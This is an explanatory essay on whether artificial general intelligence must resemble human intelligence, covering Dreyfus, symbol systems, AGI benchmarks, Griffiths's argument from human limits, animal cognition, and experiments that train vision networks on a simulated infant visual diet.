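The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence depends on bodily skill. He rejected the assumption that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules. A learner driver follows rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver changes gear without thinking of any. Dreyfus thought that most human expertise was like this, and that nobody would ever capture it in rules.

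The body matters to this argument because a situation contains endless facts and only a few of them are relevant. A program could use rules to pick out the relevant facts, but it would then need more rules to decide when those rules apply, and so on. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs. A thirsty person notices a glass of water without having to search a list of facts about the room.

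In a later edition, Dreyfus extended the point to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of written rules. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and he argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had a body that could move and get hurt in similar ways. This is close to a claim about every possible system, but it covers only systems that have to cope with the human world, because a machine in a very different environment would need other skills.

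AI researchers largely gave up on hand-written rules and turned to learning from examples, which supports Dreyfus's case against such rules. His argument that intelligence requires a body has held up less well. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 full marks for common sense, on questions such as what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, and whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread. GPT-4 had no body, but it learned from text written by people who did, so human bodies may still be part of the explanation for its common sense. A defender of Dreyfus can also fairly reply that answering a question about a falling bottle is much easier than catching one.

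### The argument from upbringing

Stefik and Price (2024) argue in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* that machines should acquire common sense and social skill as children do. They give the example of an early program that wrote captions for photographs. Given a tourist's picture of a bronze statue of a man on a horse in a Spanish square, it produced "A man riding a horse down a street next to a building". A child who has played with toy animals and ridden on a merry-go-round knows that a real horse would not stand still on a pedestal. The program had learned from a fixed collection of pictures and sentences, and had never done anything to an object, watched the result and corrected itself.

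As a social example, Stefik and Price describe a toddler whose father is carrying parcels to a closet. The boy stops playing, runs over and opens the door. To do this, the boy has to recognise what his father wants, see that his father's hands are full, predict that his father will drop something and realise that he could help. Stefik and Price think that children build each of these abilities on earlier ones, while mainstream AI tries to produce adult skills directly. Through play and teasing, children also learn that other people have different goals and that not everything they hear is true. Stefik and Price think adults rely on this experience when they decide which sources to trust, and that a system trained on text from the web has no equivalent.

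Stefik and Price say that no current approach is adequate on its own for building robust AI systems that can collaborate with people. This is a claim about what engineers can build, not a claim that every possible intelligence must have had a childhood.

They acknowledge that by April 2024 the abilities of developmental AI systems did not surpass those of children younger than toddlers, and that the approach had not scaled up to adult tasks. The systems still lacked speech, reading, writing and non-verbal communication, without which a machine can't learn most of what people teach each other. The method they recommended was therefore far behind the methods they thought inadequate. That doesn't refute them, because a slower method may be the only one that eventually works. But the case for a developmental approach rested on what children do, since no machine had reached adult competence that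 way.

Some developmental experiments have since tested whether a child-like order of training gives a network more human-like vision, a much smaller goal than adult common sense. Meanwhile, mainstream systems have improved without any childhood. On Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of reasoning about new problems, which includes planning and working out what other people believe, GPT-4 (2023) scored 0 out of 10 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 7. But both scored 0 out of 10 on storing new information from experience, and Stefik and Price consider failure to learn from experience one of the main faults of mainstream systems. Machines might still acquire this ability without a childhood. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

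The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) makes a broader version of the argument, that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective rather than mainly individual. This may well be true of people, but language models also learn from something collective, the writing of millions of people, so it is unclear whether this distinguishes them from humans.

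### The claim that intelligence requires symbols

A machine could behave very strangely and still think in the same basic way as a person. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, made a claim of this kind in 1976 when they held that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action.

A physical symbol system stores patterns that stand for things, combines them into larger expressions and applies rules that turn old expressions into new ones. In algebra, for example, the symbols include "x" and "+", an equation is an expression, and the rules let someone turn x + 3 = 5 into x = 2. A chess program does much the same with pieces, positions and legal moves.

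Newell and Simon had evidence from people and machines. They found that people solving difficult puzzles went step by step, considered several ways forward and backed up when they reached a dead end. Newell and Simon then wrote programs that solved the same problems using the same procedures. Other early programs proved theorems in logic and solved algebra problems stated in words, which many people had thought no machine could do.

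Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis covers every possible system, but they offered it as an empirical generalisation, without proof. A counterexample would refute it, and humans could be that counterexample. If Dreyfus was right that human skill mostly doesn't consist of manipulating symbols, then people have general intelligence without the process that the hypothesis requires.

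Trained neural networks are another possible kind of counterexample. In 2012 a network called AlexNet classified images far more accurately than any other program in a standard competition. Training had adjusted millions of numbers in the network until it produced the right labels. AlexNet showed that a machine can recognise objects without a programmer supplying symbols for parts such as ears or wheels, but it could only classify pictures, and the hypothesis is about general intelligence.

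Language models are much broader, but whether they count as symbol systems depends on what "symbol" means. If any pattern of zeros and ones is a symbol, then every program on a digital computer is a symbol system, language models included. The computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out in 1994 that this reading makes the hypothesis almost trivial. If a symbol has to stand for something recognisable, such as a dog or a tail, then the individual numbers inside a network generally don't qualify, but the words that a language model reads and writes do. Many current models also write out steps before they answer, trying an approach and abandoning it if it fails, much as Newell and Simon saw people do.

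A defender of the hypothesis can say that the written steps do the reasoning, while a critic can say that the network does it when it chooses each step by arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Researchers would have to look inside the network to decide between these views, since training might also have produced internal patterns that work like symbols. The networks do refute the research programme that went with the hypothesis, in which people had to design the symbols and write the rules themselves. They are weaker evidence against the claim that some kind of symbol manipulation is necessary.

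The sufficiency claim has fared worse, though nobody has refuted it. Decades of work on symbolic programs did not produce general intelligence, but a larger or better organised program might have succeeded.

### Measuring machines against people

Researchers also define AGI by reference to people when they need something to measure. Burnell and colleagues' framework at Google DeepMind and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition both divide intelligence into ten parts and compare machines with educated adults. Both mostly require human-level results, although the comparison can look like agreement that a general intelligence must be human-like.

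Burnell and colleagues are neutral about mechanism, most clearly in their treatment of memory. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but they note that these mechanisms are specific to human brains and may not matter for machines, so they propose testing only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They treat reading the same way. People take in text through their eyes or fingertips and language models receive it directly, but an AGI only has to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Burnell and colleagues also separate abilities from what they call propensities, such as a system's willingness to take risks and its usual ways of solving problems. A machine with propensities very unlike a person's could therefore outscore the median person on all ten faculties.

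The framework does make a cautious necessity claim. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but say that this still needs testing. Process also becomes relevant again when they discuss tools, because a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet. They leave such cases to the designers of each test, and ask that people get the same tools as the machines.

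Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them, leaving out physical skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without reference to human intelligence testing, which has its own definition of the term. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, because they take their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. In 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% by this measure and GPT-5 scored 57%.

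This definition comes closer to requiring a human-like process. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether machines have the same underlying abilities as people, and are suspicious of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread a huge amount of text each time it answers, and one that can't reliably recall facts may look them up.

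Their main complaint about rereading is practical, since it takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A workaround that took little computation and lasted for weeks would answer that objection. They go further when they say that looking things up is no substitute for the integrated memory that genuine learning requires. Even then they don't ask for a human mechanism, because the module they suggest for long-term memory is ordinary machine-learning engineering. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a related gap in definitions of this type, which don't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

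*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies another fact about people to machines. In people, an extreme weakness in one area usually impairs the rest, so the measure tests for adequate ability in every area, not just a high average. Hendrycks and colleagues give a good reason for part of this, which is that a system that scored 90% overall but couldn't store memories would still be badly limited. But that reason comes from what the tasks demand, and the way abilities depend on each other in people is not, on its own, a reason to expect the same in machines.

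In a few places, both frameworks require human-like behaviour. Burnell and colleagues list natural and expressive speech among the abilities a general intelligence should have. Hendrycks and colleagues give voice 3% of the total score, which includes sounding "natural and not robotic" and holding a conversation without long delays. A machine that outperformed every educated adult at everything else but spoke in a flat, robotic voice would score less than 100%, and so would not be an AGI by their definition.

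## The case that general intelligence need not be human-like

Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, call the Turing test a "sufficient but not necessary criterion" for AGI. They think it unreasonable to expect a program without a human-like body to talk about ageing or having the flu as people do. They also point out that people can't imitate a pocket calculator without long delays, and that this is no evidence that people lack intelligence.

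Language models can now talk about the flu convincingly. That weakens the example, though not the general point, which Turing had already conceded.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves human likeness out of his definitions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his 2014 definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition uses humans only as a standard of performance, which a machine could meet by any process. It doesn't prove that such a machine is possible, but anyone who thinks that only human-like processes could reach that level needs an argument beyond the meaning of the word.

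### Aircraft and birds

Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, yet they often fly much better than birds. Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, suggests that AI could develop in the same way, borrowing ideas from human cognition and then moving beyond it. For most of history, birds were the best example of flight anyone had, and flapping looked essential to it. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that a conspicuous trait of the best-known example can turn out to be optional.

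But birds and aeroplanes also have a lot in common. Anything that stays level on wings needs lift equal to its weight, and the lift is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wings and C is a number that depends on their shape and angle. The equation covers a gliding gull and an airliner alike. The airliner carries far more weight on each square metre of wing, so it has to fly much faster.

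On the forum LessWrong, ai dan uses the same history to argue that AI is like a brain. The Wright brothers studied birds at length, helped to develop simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built a machine with wings. In ai dan's view, an aeroplane is therefore much more like a bird than like a blimp.

Flight doesn't require flapping, or even wings, since balloons and rockets do without them, but everything that flies is subject to the same physics. General intelligence presumably doesn't require forgetting telephone numbers, just as flight doesn't require flapping. People who disagree about whether general intelligence must be human-like are usually thinking of less trivial traits, such as breaking a problem into parts or reasoning about causes. These could turn out to be as optional as flapping or as unavoidable as the physics of flight, and we can't tell which from the history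 of aviation.

Banerjee also doubts the comparison with flight, because well-understood physical laws govern flight, while intelligence is more closely tied to goals, values and contexts. Engineers can use those laws to calculate that a fixed wing will work, but nobody has an equally complete theory of intelligence.

An airliner is better than a sparrow only in some respects. It is faster and carries more, but it can't land on a twig. Banerjee's examples of machines that succeed without human-like reasoning include AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Both are similarly specialised, so they show that a machine can do a particular difficult task without reasoning like a human, but not that a machine could be broadly capable that way.

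### Griffiths's argument from human limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives a reason to expect that difference to extend beyond single tasks. He follows a tradition in psychology that explains how people think by working out the best solution to the problem they face. His argument has four steps:

1. Human ways of thinking are adapted to the problems that human minds have to solve.
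2. Those problems all come with limited time, limited computation and limited communication.
3. Machines don't have to work under the same limits.
4. The best solutions for machines may therefore be different, and machines may lack traits that people associate with intelligence.

People have to learn from limited data because even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing that many. GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would take over 5,000 years to say that many words. People have to make up for having less data with good inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. A machine's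 builders can often collect more data instead.

Each person also has a single brain of fixed capacity, so people break problems into parts and reuse old solutions. Griffiths thinks this is a way of saving computation, and that it seems like part of intelligence itself because it is so common in people. A machine with enough computing power could plan to its final goal without subgoals. Go experts have called some machine moves alien because they couldn't identify the goal behind them. The machine had chosen those moves because they slightly improved its chance of winning many turns later.

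Griffiths's other example is the Rubik's cube. Any starting position can be solved in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers need about 50, because they use methods with intermediate goals, such as completing one side first. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table with little structure for anyone to learn, while the human methods fit into a short booklet.

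Finally, people can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths attributes language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals partly to this limit. Machines can copy what they learn directly to other machines, so they might never need to teach each other or develop a language.

The third step of the argument is the most open to challenge. Machines also have limits, though different ones from people's. A planner that chooses among ten actions at each of 50 steps has 10^50 possible plans, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Pennachin and Goertzel say that breaking goals into subgoals is "probably necessary" for a mind, which seems to contradict Griffiths directly.

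The two claims are compatible if they concern different kinds of system. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical design for an ideal agent. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no subgoals, but it would need unlimited computation. Pennachin and Goertzel include it among algorithms that provably achieve general intelligence but are impractical. AIXI therefore supports Griffiths on what intelligence requires in principle, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that every machine people can build will have to use subgoals.

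The Rubik's cube raises a similar difficulty, because a table of solutions for one size of cube doesn't help with a larger one, while some human techniques carry over. General intelligence requires good performance on unfamiliar tasks, where compact, reusable methods help even a machine with an enormous memory. *Less is More* (2025) treats the brain's limited capacity as a design principle that favours simplicity, and not just as a handicap. If that is right, some habits that began as ways to cope with limited capacity may also be good ways to handle unfamiliar tasks.

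Griffiths himself expects machines to resemble people when they face the same limits. For example, data in particle physics and cosmology is scarce for machines as well as people, and a program that adapts to a new user has to learn quickly or the user will give up on it. Pennachin and Goertzel guess that an AGI with resources as limited as a person's would share the human mixture of general and specialised abilities.

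A machine can have different limits from people and still behave like them. A language model trained on human writing can pick up habits that people developed because of their limits, whether or not the model needs them. Griffiths's argument is therefore a good reason to think that machines need not share those habits, but a weaker reason to predict that they won't.

### The traits that Chen and colleagues call inessential

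Chen and colleagues apply this way of thinking to language models. By Johnson's account, they try to separate what intelligence requires from what people have only because of evolution. They don't require a general intelligence to be perfect, master every subject, outperform people or have a mind organised like a human's.

They then take up more specific traits. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, and the comments below it quote several of their arguments:

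- **A body.** People would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it.
- **Autonomy.** The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when someone asks, would count as intelligent without starting anything on its own.
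- **Learning from few examples.** A chess master who took ten years to learn plays just as well as one who reached the same level in a year.
- **Freedom from invented facts.** Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and cognitive biases.

Chen and colleagues use behavioural evidence to argue that current models meet the remaining requirements for general intelligence. People judge each other's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads, and no single test is decisive. Johnson describes three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two, and that few people reach the third.

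They therefore make two claims, and critics often reject only one of them. The first is that general intelligence does not require these human traits, and the second is that current models have everything it does require.

Some comments on Daily Nous challenge the claim about traits. Will Conner says he knows of no serious expert who thinks that intelligence requires a human body, and that many people would call some molluscs intelligent. The usual reason for requiring a body is that a general intelligence has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Conner also suggests that it has to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Neither requirement is especially human, and Hawking is not a counterexample to either, because he had a body and formed his own goals. If Conner's requirements are correct, general intelligence has necessary features that current language models may lack,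 but it still need not be human-like.

The chess argument shows only that slow learning can produce an excellent player. General intelligence also includes the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, and a system that needs millions of examples will do badly wherever only a few exist. Elisa Freschi similarly objects that an infant learns a language from far less data than a model does, which she takes as a sign that the infant recognises patterns in a way the model doesn't. How efficiently a system must learn depends on how much data its environment offers, which is Griffiths's point about time.

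Critics also object to how Chen and colleagues define their terms. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they use "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story notes that they first define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, but later call it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve movement. He is right that the definition and the later claim don't fit together well. A definition that requires breadth without listing human tasks avoids this problem, although someone then has to decide how much breadth is enough.

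In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro dispute the claim that current models have general intelligence. They argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill, that developers increasingly train for the tests, and that scores reveal little about how a system copes with new conditions. Some of the workplace studies they cite are from 2023 and so are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but their objection to inferring broad ability from a list of scores doesn't depend on those studies.

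Like Block, Marcus and his co-authors object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Marcus and his co-authors also describe a 2025 comparison in which language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. The models' ratings often matched the humans' ratings, although the models relied on different criteria. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident answers.

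The models in this example are criticised for using different criteria from people and for being confident without good evidence. Only the overconfidence counts directly against their intelligence, because it is a fault in any judge, human or not, and it shows up in what the models do. Using different criteria might be harmless, but it matters if it leads to mistakes elsewhere, which more testing could reveal.

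The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that it isn't bias to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person. A quick look is enough to identify an apple in a grocer's shop, but not if many people had spent years making imitation apples and some might be on the shelf. Similarly, knowing that a speaker is an unassisted human is part of the evidence that there is intelligence behind the words. Maudlin would find the inference more plausible for an evolved silicon-based alien, so he isn't saying that intelligence has to be human. He objects to treating output as sufficient, and he relies on the same kind of lookup table as Block.

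### Competence, performance and anthropocentric bias

Even if Maudlin is right that machines need closer examination than people, that examination can be unfair. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe how in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They distinguish performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, from competence, which is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail from nerves despite knowing the material.

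Researchers watch for language models that pass a test without having the competence it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers pay much less attention to models that have the competence but fail for an unrelated reason. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure as a lack of competence.

One of their examples concerns grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets is holding are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the words between them. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen gave the task to newer, larger models and put a few examples in their prompts. These models did as well as people or better,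 including on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced.

The newer models may have been better at grammar, so the difference between the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. But examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so if a model does better with them, the test without them understated its competence. Similarly, in 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues found that letting a model write more reasoning before it answered improved its results on difficult mathematics and science questions, so a failure with little room to reason would have been poor evidence of what that model could do.

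Someone could misuse this defence to explain away any failure by blaming the test. Models solved analogies between strings of letters well until Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet. Webb and colleagues blamed the test, replying that the new version required counting, which the models did badly, and so didn't show a lack of skill at analogies. Millière and Rathkopf accept such an excuse only if the extra demand reduces performance and is separate from the ability being tested. Whether counting is separate from making analogies depends partly on what an analogy is. Looking inside the model to find which mechanism failed would provide better evidence than arguing about the test.

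Millière and Rathkopf call the other mistake mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing the ability of a system that does as well as people merely because it uses a different method. A program that stores a long list of sums isn't competent at addition, because it can't do a sum that isn't on the list. A network that has learned a general procedure is competent, even if no person adds that way. Competence depends on how far the method extends, not on whether it resembles a human one. The limited reach of Block's table is therefore a better reason to reject it than its being unlike a person.

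They also consider the reply that human cognition is the only clear example of thinking with language, so it must be the standard for language models, which learn from human writing. They agree that research has to start with human abilities, because otherwise nobody would know what to look for. But those abilities are only a guide, and a system that lacks one of them may have something else that serves the same function.

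Grammar and addition are single abilities, so none of this shows that a general intelligence unlike human intelligence exists. But researchers who reject every unfamiliar method and count every failure against a system would not recognise such an intelligence if they had one.

### Strange intelligence and the single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles human intelligence, from the strange intelligence they expect AI to have. The difference is a matter of degree. A dog's intelligence is in most ways more familiar than an octopus's, and AI's mixture of superhuman abilities and serious weaknesses would be stranger than either.

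An uneven profile of this kind makes it hard to say how intelligent a system is overall. Suppose a machine scores 90 for mathematics and 30 for vision, and a person scores 50 and 70. The machine is more intelligent overall if mathematics counts for more than half of the total, and the person is if it counts for less. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no correct set of weights exists, because the possible goals and environments are too many and varied for anyone to list and compare without making arbitrary choices.

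Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore reject the idea that AI will progress from narrow intelligence through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom describes this progression when he writes of machines below the "human baseline" that might one day reach and then pass it. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, there may be no moment when a machine is about as intelligent as a person. Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, says that today's chatbots would have to become worse at some things to match a normal person. She warns that people who don't expect superintelligence until AI acts just like them could be caught off guard.

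Some comparisons are still possible without a common scale. A system that did better than people at everything would score higher under any weights. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires nearly that, so it can stand even if the objection rules out his ladder. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a machine with the median person on each of ten faculties, which also avoids combining the faculties into one number, although someone still had to choose the ten. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reply that superiority at everything is unlikely, but that is a prediction about AI and doesn't follow from the argument about weights.

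Bizarre errors need not show a lack of general intelligence. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image classifier give an absurd label. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that were in the pictures but that people couldn't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the classifiers of the time had learned nothing real about the objects. People also make ridiculous mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

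How much a weakness matters depends on what it prevents a system from doing. Optical illusions fool people, for example, but rarely stop them from finding their way around. A machine with one odd blind spot could likewise be generally intelligent without being human-like, but one with enough serious weaknesses would fall short of any reasonable threshold for general intelligence.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

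Animals provide evidence that doesn't depend on predictions about machines. Corvids, the family of birds that includes crows, ravens and jays, last shared an ancestor with apes more than 300 million years ago. Their brains are small and lack the six-layered cortex found in mammals. Yet *The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004) reviews evidence that corvids make tools, remember particular past events, plan for the future and take account of what other birds know. Flexible problem-solving evidently doesn't require a brain built like an ape's.

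Emery and Clayton also concluded that crows and apes share a set of cognitive tools: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection (thinking ahead). Because people have these abilities too, defenders of human-likeness can argue that different brains arrived at them because intelligence requires them, even if it doesn't require a layered cortex.

Another explanation is that crows and apes face similar problems. Both live in complicated social groups and have to find food that is scattered or hard to extract. Emery and Clayton attribute the similarity to these shared demands. This would be convergence, in which separate systems become alike because they face the same demands, without copying each other. The similarity would then show which abilities are useful for that way of life, but not whether an intelligence with very different problems would need them. Researchers may also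 overestimate the similarity, because they tend to look in animals for abilities they already know from people.

Octopuses are a better test because they are less like people in both respects. Their line separated from that of vertebrates more than 500 million years ago, most of their neurons are in their arms, and many species live mostly alone. Yet they can learn to open jars and find their way through mazes. But as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, octopuses still have to get around, find food and mate, like other animals with bodies. If they also turned out to reason about causes and think ahead, that could still be because every animal needs to. And since animals' abilities are often narrow, a sceptic can accept everything researchers have found in crows and octopuses and still deny that either is generally intelligent.

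## What developmental training shows and what it leaves unproved

Newborn babies see blurred images with faded colours and little contrast, and their eyesight takes years to mature. Most image-recognition networks are trained on sharp, full-colour pictures from the start. They also rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. If a picture shows an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin, an adult will almost always call it an aeroplane, but a standard network is more likely to call it an elephant. People's strong shape bias may come from their poor early eyesight.

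In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks while simulating how human eyesight matures from infancy. This developmental route is much narrower than the childhood Stefik and Price recommend, because only the eyesight develops.

### How the visual diet works

Lu and colleagues gathered measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and fitted smooth curves to them. During training the network has a simulated age, and a program degrades each picture to roughly what a person of that age could see. Three properties of the pictures improve with age:

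- For visual acuity, the program blurs the picture. The width of the blur is σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x), where w is the width of the picture in pixels and x is the acuity. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet from an object to see what a person with normal vision sees from 600 feet. In a picture 100 pixels wide, σ is 4 pixels at 20/600, 0.4 at 20/60 and about 0.13 at a normal 20/20.
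- For colour, the program mixes a grey version of the picture with the original. The share of the original rises from 0% for a newborn to 100% for an adult.
- For contrast sensitivity, which is the ability to see faint differences between light and dark, the program separates the picture into striped patterns of different widths (a Fourier transform). It deletes the faint patterns and puts the rest back together.

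A pattern counts as faint if its power is below

T = Pβ(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, t is the simulated age in months, and β and λ are settings that the experimenters choose. In two of the three main versions β is 0.0001. At C = 0 in early infancy, the network therefore loses every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. At C = 1 it loses nothing.

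Most of the experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Lu and colleagues tried many settings and found a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy, so they kept three versions. In DVD-S, which favours shape, the simulated age rises by one month with each pass through the training pictures, so the network spends the longest with poor eyesight. The age rises by four months per pass in DVD-P, which favours accuracy, and by two months in DVD-B, which is a compromise. Lu and colleagues then tested all the networks on ordinary sharp pictures.

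### Shape bias and robustness

The main test uses pictures like the elephant-skinned aeroplane, in which shape and texture belong to different objects. The shape bias is

number of shape answers / (number of shape answers + number of texture answers).

Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90, while most networks score between 0.2 and 0.4. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 after training on a small set of 280,000 pictures and a large set of 1.5 million.

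| Training | Shape bias, small set | Shape bias, large set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| DVD-P | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| DVD-B | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DVD-S | 0.94 | 0.90 |

On the large set, the standard network classified 63.0% of ordinary pictures correctly and DVD-P classified 65.0%. DVD-B was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than the standard network. A moderate amount of simulated infancy made the network more human-like and slightly more accurate, but a larger amount made it even more human-like and less accurate than the standard network.

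The score leaves out pictures for which the network names neither the shape nor the texture. A network that named the shape in 30 pictures out of 100, the texture in 10 and something else in 60 would have a shape bias of 0.75, even though it recognised fewer than a third of the shapes. The score therefore measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, not how well it recognises shapes.

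Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a market, form the outline of an object. The standard ResNet-50 named the hidden shape 8.7% of the time. DVD-S did much better, at 36.2%, but still missed most of the shapes.

The networks with a simulated infancy were also better at classifying damaged pictures. At high levels of damage, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the standard network when the damage was noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate for faults such as heavy compression. It also did better against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture that make classifiers mislabel it. Under the strongest version of one attack, DVD-B was 39% accurate and the standard network was 11% accurate. Networks trained on attacked pictures, which is the usual defence, resisted this sort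 of attack well, but they did worse than DVD-B when the attack consisted of random noise, and their training took 4.6 times as long.

The rise in shape bias also appeared in eight other network architectures, with three sets of training pictures, and in networks that learned without labels. Many of these comparisons used only one trained network per condition, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 0.34 and 0.83 is large.

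Timing is weaker evidence that the model resembles children. DVD-B had a strong shape bias by a simulated age of about 20 months, and children show one by about two years. But the model reached 20 months on its tenth pass through the pictures because the experimenters counted each pass as two months. They chose that setting for its balance of shape bias and accuracy, and another could have produced a different age.

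### Contrast carries most of the effect

Earlier work on simulated infancy concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues trained a separate network for every combination of the three changes, and found that blur on its own did little. It raised the shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, and blur and colour together raised it to 0.44. Contrast alone raised it to 0.73, about three quarters of the way to the 0.85 that this experiment recorded for the full diet. (The methods section describes contrast alone as "matching" the full diet, but with one network per condition the remaining gap could be real or could be chance.)

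The likely reason is that blurring removes fine detail but keeps all coarse patterns, including faint ones that contain little beyond texture. The contrast filter removes faint patterns of any width, which leaves mostly strong, coarse structure, such as the outline of a dark animal against a bright sky. With little else to learn from, the network has to learn outlines.

On this explanation, infancy matters because it hides texture for a while. Anything else that made texture useless during training might work too.

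### The same pictures in a different order

A simulated infancy changes both what a network sees and when it sees it. To separate the two, Lu and colleagues trained networks on the same range of blur, contrast and colour, but in shuffled order. After about 20 simulated months, networks trained in the normal developmental order kept a clearly higher shape bias than the shuffled ones. This comparison used three networks for each order, so it is more reliable than most of the others.

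Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) also tested the reverse sequence in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. Their networks learned without labels from videos of objects. One version was trained on pictures that began nearly grey and gradually gained colour. Its error on damaged pictures, measured on a standard scale, was 84.8. The error was 87.3 with the same pictures in shuffled order, 90.8 with full colour throughout, and 94.1 with a sequence from colour to grey. Of the six-point improvement over full colour, 3.5 points came from the mixture of pictures and 2.5 from their order. The reversed sequence did worse than both versions without a sequence, so gradual change alone doesn't explain the benefit.

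Cai and colleagues then trained networks on video from a head-mounted camera that a child wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. During the first 30% of training, the pictures grew sharper and more colourful. The rest of the training was standard. They used two learning methods, SimCLR and DINO, and two architectures, ResNet and the vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the networks' shape bias in per cent.

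| Network | Infant order | Shuffled order | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 29.1 | 21.1 | 19.8 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 45.1 | 34.2 | 41.1 |
| DINO, ViT | 19.2 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO, ResNet | 24.0 | 21.7 | 19.3 |

The infant order gave a higher figure than the shuffled order in all four networks. Its advantage over standard training was much less consistent, and in one case it disappeared. These figures are low compared with Lu and colleagues' partly because Cai and colleagues used only three kinds of object and a stricter formula, which counts some pictures against a network when it names neither the shape nor the texture. Still, Cai and colleagues are generous in calling the result a "human-like" shape bias.

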